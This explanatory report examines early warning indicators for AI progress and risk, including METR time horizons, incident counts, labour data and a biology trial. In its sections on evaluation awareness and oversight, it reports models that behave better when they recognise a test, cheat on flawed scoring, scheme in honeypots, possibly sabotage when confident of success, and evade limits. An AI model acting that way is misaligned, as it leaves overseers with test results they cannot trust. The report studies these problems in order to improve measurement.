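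The comparison indicators show mixed results. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at the same time. METR researchers suggested a possible reason on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use a long output, and improving that ability can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on that later stage of training.

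This explanation is plausible, but it makes the capability indexes a weak check on the loss data, because they would look smooth throughout if OpenAI's gains from long outputs slowed just as its pretraining improved. Anthropic's loss is a better comparison, because Anthropic did not share OpenAI's history. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on 4 December, and Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. A backlog at OpenAI would produce that difference but could not explain any acceleration at Anthropic.

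### How much of Anthropic's faster research is due to AI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much better access than outsiders usually get. According to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below 50% after accounting for the growth in computing power for experiments.

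The argument uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, with labour including work by AI. If AI triples effective labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. If computing triples as well, progress becomes three times as fast. An observer who ignored the increase in computing would credit AI with the entire change, although labour accounts for 55% of it on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli says that the main result does not depend on this exact equation.

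Whether computing counts as a confounder here depends on why Anthropic bought it. If investors would have paid for the chips anyway, their effect isn't due to automation and should be subtracted from the estimate. But by Tadepalli's own reasoning, more productive researchers give a company a strong incentive to buy more computing. If so, some of the extra chips are a result of automation, and subtracting the effect of all of them would understate what AI has done. A forecast of how fast Anthropic will move next year should include the effect of chips bought because of automation, while an estimate of whether research could keep accelerating without more chips should exclude it.

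A related bias affects measures of algorithmic efficiency, or how much computing better methods save. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods save more as training runs grow, and gives an example with invented numbers. In the example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 units of computing, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10 units to match it. This suggests a gain of about 3.3 times. When the company tries the 2026 methods with only 1 unit, the amount it used in 2025, the old methods would have needed 2.5 units to match the result. The gain at constant computing is therefore 2.5 times, and the rest came from the larger run. Davidson expects the bias to be small in practice, because companies probably measure progress every few months, before training runs have grown much.

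The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The best ECI scores accelerated in 2024 because OpenAI's did, and OpenAI then pulled ahead of everyone else. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the slope of its scores roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents for the first acceleration, because agents were not good enough in 2024, so nostalgebraist suggests that the second may only reflect Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

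The order of events is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle the question. Anthropic's staff were handing most of their programming to agents in the same period, so the late 2025 timing fits both explanations. OpenAI's lack of a second acceleration is better evidence, since its staff had coding agents too. But if gw is right about OpenAI's trouble with pretraining, that trouble could have cancelled out a boost from agents. Settling the question probably requires internal facts, such as when Anthropic scaled up its reinforcement learning and how much faster its experiments ran afterward.

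METR saw some evidence of this kind, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so more access would help outsiders less than they might hope. Public projects allow a more direct approach. According to METR's *Notes*, researchers in April 2026 classified the human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Sorting improvements by who made them avoids the need to infer the cause from the shape of a curve, although a small public contest may not resemble research at a leading laboratory.

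### Why incident counts rise

The Loss of Control Observatory collects cases in which AI systems acted against their users' intentions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with government funding. The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up 93.67% from June, according to *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. That implies 158 in June. The Guardian covered the rise in August, and PhoneArena, summarising the Guardian's story, wrote that such incidents had doubled.

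June was not an unusually quiet month. The observatory began in November 2025 and had counted 1,664 incidents by August. If that total runs to the end of July, the eight months before July averaged about 170 incidents each. The increase from 158 in June to 306 in July is also much too large to be random variation if incidents are independent. Something changed, but not necessarily the behaviour of AI systems.

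PhoneArena notes that the observatory relies on incidents that users report on X. Its count is therefore the product of four quantities: how much people use AI agents, how often agents misbehave, how often people notice and post about it, and what share of those posts the observatory finds. If use grew by 10% in July, people became 60% more likely to post, and the observatory found 10% more of the posts, the count would rise by a factor of about 1.94 (1.1 × 1.6 × 1.1) even if agents misbehaved no more often.

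People had good reason to post more about AI incidents. On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) described several incidents from the previous few weeks in which advanced models got past the limits set on them and acted against real systems. Someone who had just read about these would be more likely to see an agent's odd behaviour as part of a pattern and share it. The observatory could test this by sorting incidents by the day they happened, not the day they were posted, and comparing the weeks before and after the first big story. It could also count complaints on X about ordinary software. If those stayed level while AI incidents doubled, a general increase in complaining would be an unlikely cause.

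Growth in use is easier to correct for, in principle, by counting incidents per task, but this doesn't correct for changes in how often people report incidents. Suppose reported incidents double from 100 to 200 while agents' work triples from 10 million tasks to 30 million. The reported rate falls by a third, from 10 per million tasks to 6.7. But if people got used to agents misbehaving and became half as likely to post about it, the true rate rose by a third.

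The danger can rise even as the rate of incidents per task falls. If every incident has the same small chance of becoming a serious loss of control, twice as many incidents mean about twice the danger, however many tasks went well. The rate is the better measure for a developer who wants to know whether a new model is safer than the last, but a government that wants to know how likely a serious incident is this year needs the total number of incidents, corrected for changes in reporting.

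Companies that run the agents could avoid most of these problems by taking a random sample of, say, 100,000 agent tasks every month, having reviewers apply the same written definition to each, and publishing the number of incidents they find. At 10 incidents per million tasks, the sample would contain only about one, so this method works for common kinds of misbehaviour but not for rare and serious ones. Finding those still requires reports from users, and the observatory's count is a reasonable way to decide which cases to investigate.

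### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Employment is a late indicator for most decisions about AI, but a labour ministry might use it to decide when to expand retraining. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payroll records from the company ADP. They found that between late 2022 and July 2025, employment fell by 6% among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, such as software development, while it grew by 6% to 9% among older workers in the same occupations.

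Rising interest rates are an obvious rival explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology companies had hired heavily while rates were low. Companies that had over-hired would probably have stopped recruiting around then even without generative AI.

A hiring freeze also shrinks this age group quickly, even if the employer dismisses nobody. The range from 22 to 25 covers four years, so about a quarter of the group turns 26 every year, while older groups hold steady or grow. Any hiring freeze would therefore produce the contrast between young and old that looks like evidence of AI replacing beginners.

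Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same company at the same time, which removes any shock that affects all of a company's jobs equally. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs still showed a relative decline of 13%. The pattern was not confined to computer occupations, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. The last result is the most persuasive, because it is hard to see why interest rates would affect these two kinds of jobs differently.

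These comparisons make interest rates and over-hiring unlikely to be the whole explanation, but either could still have contributed. A company that needs to save money may cut junior programmers and keep junior care staff, and in a comparison within that company, the difference would look like an effect of AI. Timing can help separate these causes. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, so if expensive borrowing was the main cause, junior hiring in exposed jobs should recover after some delay. A gap that kept widening for years afterwards would be much stronger evidence for AI, particularly if it widened most at companies that had adopted AI early.

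A ministry doesn't always need to establish the cause of a change before acting. If it would offer retraining to young programmers regardless of why they lost their jobs, the cause makes little difference to the decision. The cause matters a great deal if the ministry is choosing between a temporary hiring subsidy, which suits a slump that will pass, and changes to what colleges teach.

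## Finding what the measurement cannot see

An indicator can respond to the right cause but capture only part of what it is meant to measure. In AI, this measurement gap has four common sources: the best models score close to the test's maximum, the test differs from real work, the models detect that they are being tested, or outsiders have no access to the system. Some of these gaps hide danger and others exaggerate it, so people who know an indicator has a gap still need to find out which way it errs.

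### How METR measures time horizon

Individual benchmarks saturate increasingly quickly, and none allows a meaningful comparison of models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed a common scale, the time each task takes a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives a single very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. These people don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

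chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the agent has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a 12-hour task and 30% for a 48-hour task. If the test contains no 48-hour tasks, the 30% figure comes entirely from the shape of the curve.

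When a model has a 50% chance of success at a given task length, its chance usually varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR revised its task set to 228 tasks and increased the number that would take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. But it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the other 26.

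### Why the longest time horizons are so uncertain

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as any task in METR's test, none of which exceeded 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this task set.

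The interval mainly reflects which tasks happened to be in the test. Alexander Barry of METR examined the effect of making other reasonable choices in the analysis.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
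| Leave out the public tasks and correct the lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is the oddest, because crediting the model with more successes lowers its score. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve, and it then falls to 50% at a longer task length. Part of the 12-hour figure therefore came from mistakes on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

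The public tasks matter because a developer could have trained a model on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, a small group of AI research engineering tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Barry thinks these scores are probably legitimate, and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

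Errors in task lengths are harder to correct. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, and this inflates the horizons of the best models. The correction in the table assumes that the errors follow a simple pattern, and Barry can't rule out a true reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. A cruder correction, which treats every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowers recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

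METR's published time horizons could be too short rather than too long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. Counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The growth rate is much more robust than the level. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, because an error that affects all models alike cancels out in comparisons between them. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and recent progress would look slower than it was. Changing the tasks can also change the trend. METR's January revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, largely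 because the estimates for old models fell while those for recent ones rose.

The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who uses a doubling time to set an alert threshold should probably recalculate it without the models whose time horizons were between two and 30 minutes, to check whether it changes.

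METR's November update has since added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The tests can now measure higher levels of capability, but METR does not regard the problem as solved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

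### Why a saturated test cannot give an all-clear

Suppose a model completes 29 of 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or longer. If the alert threshold is eight hours, that is plenty of evidence to raise an alarm. But the test can't show that the model is below a critical level of 40 hours, because a model that can do 20-hour tasks and one that can do 200-hour tasks might both score 29.

When a model already completes 29 of a test's 31 tasks, the test also can't show much about the next model. If that model completes 30, the difference is only one task, and a score of 29 is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from 79% to 99%. A laboratory that sees scores level off here might conclude that progress has stopped, when the test just can't measure it any more.

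A test is more useful for reassurance when the model fails it. If a model fails nearly all of a set of eight-hour tasks, with good tools and a generous budget, that is decent evidence that it can't do 40-hour ones. An all-clear therefore requires tasks well above the critical level, and they must be ready before models reach it. METR's experience suggests this is expensive, since someone has to write each task and, ideally, pay several experts to spend days on it.

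### When test scores differ from real work

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet they believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

The result is old, and it covered an unusual group of developers, who knew their code well and so had less to gain from help. But the mismatch between what they believed and what was measured is still a problem for every indicator that relies on staff surveys. If a regulator had set an alert threshold at a reported speed-up of 15%, these developers' reports would have crossed it even though their work had slowed down.

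METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and ran into a selection problem. By February 2026, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. In METR's raw estimates, AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but neither result was clearly different from no effect.

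When developers withhold the tasks AI would help with, a trial probably makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI would save 25% of the time. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no saving. As the tools improve, people withhold more tasks, so the bias grows along with the true effect.

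METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions one way around this, which is to analyze coding agents' transcripts automatically. METR's *Notes* describe an attempt with 5,305 transcripts from its own technical staff. The method doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but METR used it to find only an upper limit on the productivity gain. One likely reason is that people give agents work they would otherwise have skipped, so the time a person would have needed for that work overstates the time saved.

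Benchmarks of real programming problems can miss whether a model's code is good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in existing software and scores each fix by running tests. METR found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. If that proportion applied to a model with a score of 80%, only about 40% of its attempts would be good enough to use as submitted. Some of the rejected fixes might need only a reviewer's comment and a second attempt, so the model could be more useful than the 40% suggests.

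Thomas Kwa of METR argues that benchmarks are likely to overestimate models' real-world performance, because any task that software can score automatically can also be used for training, and laboratories train heavily on such tasks. To avoid the overestimate, testers would have to build tasks more realistic than the laboratories' own, which is hard.

Time horizons differ widely between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are fairly similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about two minutes.

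For its November update, METR tested models on some work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results begin to fill the gap in data on high-level research tasks, and they are reassuring for now. But designing evaluations for METR is a narrow task, and the staff who score the results will need to keep their marking consistent from year to year as they get used to AI work.

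The largest estimate of the gap comes from a commentator. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark time horizons at 80% success with data on real work inside two companies. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the OpenAI ratio held generally, a model with a benchmark horizon of 33 hours would achieve 80% success at OpenAI only on tasks of up to one hour.

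Dividing every time horizon by 33 would be a mistake, because Naam's benchmark figures are themselves estimates, extrapolated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The companies' tasks also assume knowledge of the project that METR's testers lack, so an hour of work for an OpenAI engineer may take a newcomer much longer. That would explain part of the ratio without any difference in what the model can do. The direction of the gap still seems solid, and its size makes it unsafe to convert a benchmark horizon directly into a share of jobs or research that AI can take over.

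### A biology trial

Benchmark scores have worried biologists because AI models answer questions about laboratory work very well, sometimes better than experts. Making a dangerous pathogen requires physical skill as well as knowledge. A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether models give novices that skill. It ran from June to August 2025 with 153 participants, who attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Some participants could use AI models and the internet, while others could use only the internet.

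Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five individual tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, although a gap of this size could be due to chance.

Anyone who treated the benchmark scores as a direct measure of what novices can do would have expected a much bigger effect than the trial found. The trial doesn't rule out an effect, because so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also tested models from the middle of 2025, and laboratories had released better ones by the time the results came out. *Notes* includes lessons on the role of such trials in safety testing from Luca Righetti, who helped run an AI and biology trial.

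A trial like this takes months, while a benchmark takes days, so a government that relied on trials alone would have good information about models no longer in use. Benchmarks can serve as the early indicator if readers remember that a high score has not so far meant a comparable gain in the laboratory. A low score would be more informative, because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't guide a novice through the work.

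### Models that recognise a test

Safety testers often use honeypots, staged situations that give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave. The results are useful only if the model acts in these situations as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test.

For *Measuring alignment eval tells*, published in METR's *Notes* in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment (for misbehaviour) and 36 tests of capability (for skill). Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or because they spotted the honeypot.

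The study compares alignment tests with capability tests rather than with real use, so it doesn't directly measure whether models can tell a test from ordinary work. The result is still worrying, because a model that can identify an alignment test could behave better on it than it otherwise would. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models at OpenAI, acting as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. This evidence suggests that the tests exaggerated the danger, whereas most people worry that tests understate it.

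Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap was also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. For example, a model that thinks it is being tested for persistence may push past a restriction that it would respect in real use.

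By contrast, *AutoHoney*, from Google DeepMind, found that recognising the test usually made the models it tested scheme less, though some schemed anyway. It placed honeypots in four real codebases and used models whose instructions or other cues gave them a conflicting goal.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a honeypot, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate only went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative. It needn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because the added line said what the benchmark measured as well as that there was one.

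Fable 5.2 had also seemed unusually honest on the rest of peralice's benchmark, with a cheating rate of about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, it exploited the flaws. Someone who saw only the honeypot results would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

This kind of gap can produce a false trend. Suppose two models both cheat 34% of the time when they don't recognise a test and 7% of the time when they do. If the older model recognises 20% of tests, testers will record a cheating rate of about 29%. If the newer one recognises 80%, they will record about 12%. The recorded rate has more than halved, but both models are still equally likely to cheat when they don't think they are being tested.

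Correcting for this requires knowing how often a model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Developers publish more about the first than the second. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, an automated judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema found almost no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers know the safety results are less reliable but can't adjust them.

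Testers could learn more by running each honeypot in several versions, including one that states the true purpose, one that states a false purpose and one that copies real work as closely as possible. If scores differ greatly between versions, a single score is not a good guide to real use. OpenAI says it has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly. This is better still, but only a company with access to records of real use can do it.

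### Systems and data that outsiders never see

METR's public chart covers only publicly available models, and METR tells readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable ones. Its staff can't test every model, and an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Its 2026 list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The gap for unreleased models can be large even if a laboratory's internal models are only a few months ahead of its public ones. Suppose time horizons double every four months and a laboratory's best internal model is eight months ahead of its best public one. If the public model has a horizon of 15 hours, the internal one has a horizon of 60. A government that set its alert threshold at 40 hours would not see a model cross it on the public chart for another five or six months.

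Giving evaluators access to a company doesn't remove the gap, because the company may control what they can publish. Anthropic heavily redacted the assessment of its research, but METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusion, but they can see where evidence is missing.

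An earlier review had much narrower access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic used neither the veto nor its right to redact, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. The veto still matters, because if companies can block reviews, the ones that appear may be the favourable ones, and readers can't know how many others there were. A simple remedy is for evaluators to announce each review when it begins, so that readers can notice if one never appears.

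Monitoring inside a laboratory is also incomplete. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring, tests and audits as methods that each fall short in some respects.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

An indicator's interval can be wide enough to span an alert threshold. In the earlier example, the alert threshold was 15 hours and the critical level was 40 hours. Opus 4.6's central estimate of 12 hours was below both, but the top of its interval, 66 hours, was above both. An alert based only on the central estimate would not have triggered, although the data could not rule out that the model had passed the critical level.

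One solution is to tie different responses to different ends of the range. A minor response, such as commissioning longer tasks or testing more often, can start when the upper end crosses the threshold. A major one, such as stopping a training run, can wait until the lower end crosses it or better evidence arrives. With intervals as wide as these, the first rule would produce many false alarms, so it suits only responses that do little harm when they turn out to be unnecessary.

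The range should include more than statistical error. A useful entry for Opus 4.6 might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | About 12 hours at 50% success |
| 95% interval | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Other reasonable analyses | 5 to 9 hours |
| Longest task in the test | Under 30 hours, mostly with estimated lengths |
| Kind of work | Self-contained software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks |
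| Not covered | Work with other people, physical work, unreleased models |

The third row is worth giving separately because the other analyses are all below the central estimate. Someone who saw only the interval might think the true value was more likely to be far above 12 hours than below it. The row isn't final, since counting people's failed attempts would raise the figures again.

### Marking what nobody has measured

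A blank in a table of warning signs can stand for at least five different findings. Each should have its own label, because a blank is easy to read as good news.

| Label | What happened | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | Testers looked and would probably have noticed | The behaviour is rare in situations like the test |
| Inconclusive | Testers looked, but the test was weak or the model may have recognised it | Little |
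| Beyond range | The model completed nearly everything | It is at least this capable |
| Withheld | Somebody measured it, but the result is secret | Nothing about the result |
| Not measured | Nobody looked | Nothing |

When testers report that they found no cases of a behavior, they should also report the highest rate consistent with that result. If they run 300 independent trials and see no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they would notice only half of all cases, it could be as high as 2%. For a model that does a million comparable tasks a year, 2% would be 20,000 cases.

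The UK AI Security Institute tested three Anthropic models for sabotage of safety research and found none. It also warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this. So the result belongs under "not found" for ordinary opportunities, and under "inconclusive" for a model that waits for a safe moment.

In the earlier example, the absence of a signal lowered the chance of the event from 2% to about 0.2%, but that holds only if somebody checked the indicator. If nobody did, the chance stays at 2%, and recording "not measured" as "not present" would make the event look about nine times less likely than it is.

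A missing measurement is sometimes evidence. If a laboratory has published a figure every quarter and stops just as the figure nears an alert threshold, readers should slightly raise their estimate of the figure, because a company has more reason to withhold bad news than good. The laboratory might also have stopped because the test was saturated or the staff who ran it left. Readers would not have to guess if laboratories committed in advance to publishing either the figure or the reason for its absence.

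## Testing a signal before the event has ever happened

Some entries in a table of warning signs are blank because a detection rate can only be calculated from past events, and AI systems have never taken over a laboratory's research. The false alarm rate is slightly easier to estimate, because every year without the event counts as a case. Even the first event would not help much with the detection rate. If a signal preceded that event, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 2.5% to 100%. After five events, all preceded by the signal, the lower bound would still be only 48%.

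Sarma and colleagues compare forecasting human-level AI to early climate projection and pandemic planning, where the stakes are high but events are too rare to give forecasters regular feedback. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when such AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts closely resembled both non-experts' forecasts and older forecasts that had already failed.

People therefore have to test signals on something other than the event itself. Studying only dramatic past changes, which seem the natural choice, can make a worthless signal look good.

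### Populations that collapsed by chance

In 1968 the Supreme Court of California overturned a conviction that rested on a calculation. A mathematics instructor had put the chance that a random person would match the description the victim gave at less than 1 in 12 million. The lower courts had treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent, a mistake statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. If six million people could have committed the crime, there is about a 39% chance that at least one innocent person among them matches the description.

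*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) argues that ecologists risk a similar mistake when they test warning signals on historical collapses. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that tends to die out once it falls below a certain size. Births and deaths were random, but conditions never got worse, so a valid signal of deterioration should not have gone off. Given enough time, some populations still fell below that size by chance.

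They took the 266 populations that collapsed and examined the period just before each collapse, stopping while the population was still above the threshold. They calculated two popular indicators in a moving window: variance, and autocorrelation, which is how closely each value resembles the one before. They then measured whether each indicator was rising, using a statistic called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) ÷ all pairs

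The values 2, 3, 5, 4 contain five pairs in which the later value is higher and one in which it is lower, so τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Many of the collapsed populations had a much higher τ than simulated populations in general, although nothing had been pushing them towards collapse.

The random forces in the simulation explain this. A population that shrinks tends to recover, so it crosses the threshold only through a quick run of bad luck. During that run, the population size swings widely and each value resembles the last, which is what the two indicators measure. These cases should not count as successes, even though the populations did collapse, because collapse was still unlikely when the signal appeared.

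Discarding the last stretch of data is impractical because nobody knows where the unlucky run began, and in a population that really is deteriorating, the cut could remove the true signal. Boettiger and Hastings had more success with a stricter indicator, a fitted model with a parameter for how fast the system is approaching a tipping point. In all 266 cases, the parameter was indistinguishable from zero. They don't claim that this method is immune to the problem. In their view, the only real solution is to run many comparable systems and count those that survive as well as those that collapse.

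Analysts can easily make the same mistake with AI. Suppose an analyst picks ten sudden advances and finds that hiring at the company responsible had jumped before eight of them. If hiring also jumped in 60 of 200 comparable periods without an advance, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. The signal would raise a 2% probability of an advance to only about 5%, which the analyst could not have calculated from the ten advances alone.

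### Temperature alarms in beehives

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperature records taken every 20 minutes inside ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Five hives were infested with parasitic mites and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Critical slowing down is the tendency of a system near certain tipping points to recover more slowly from disturbances, which makes variance and autocorrelation rise.

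The study separates three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the system can have a tipping point of this kind, whether realistic data would show the tipping point approaching, and whether the signal distinguishes colonies that will collapse from those that won't. Mathematical models of a colony have such a tipping point. But in simulations, a year of data never produced a lasting, statistically significant signal, however often the researchers sampled. Significant signals took about 1,600 days to emerge, which is far longer than a beekeeper can wait.

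To answer the third question, Proverbio and colleagues measured the area under each indicator's ROC curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen collapsing hive shows a stronger signal than a randomly chosen surviving one, so an indicator with an area of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
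| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but the surviving hives showed similar trends. Anyone who had studied only the five infested hives would probably have reported that the signals worked.

Falling mean temperature was the best signal, but it was still a poor alarm. With 20-minute readings and the threshold that best separated hives that collapsed from those that survived, it went off in all ten hives, at a median date of 20 September for the hives that collapsed and 23 September for the survivors. With daily averages, it went off in all five surviving hives but only three of the five that collapsed. Healthy hives cool in autumn too. An imperfect alert a month early could still help a beekeeper, as Proverbio and colleagues suggest, but if every hive triggers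 one, the beekeeper could save money by treating all the hives in September without buying sensors.

Ten hives are too few to tell a weak indicator from a useless one. If each hive counts once, an uninformative indicator would score 0.32 or lower, or 0.68 or higher, about 40% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence against relying on these signals than of exactly how bad they are.

### Smaller events of the same kind

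Before AI takes over a laboratory's research, the laboratory can test warning signals on individual teams, where the same change can happen many times. Suppose it has 40 teams, and in 12 of them AI systems come to do nearly all of the research within a year. In nine of those 12, AI systems had begun to propose more than half of the experiments at least three months earlier. AI systems also began to propose more than half of the experiments in seven of the other 28 teams, but no takeover followed. The signal therefore has a detection rate of 75%, a false alarm rate of 25% and a likelihood ratio of 3.

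These are real cases and they include survivors, which is more than most AI indicators have. But the teams all use the same models, so one new release could set off the signal in every team in the same week, and the 40 cases would then be closer to one independent case. The lead time may also not apply to a whole laboratory, which can't hand over all its work and still have other teams checking the results.

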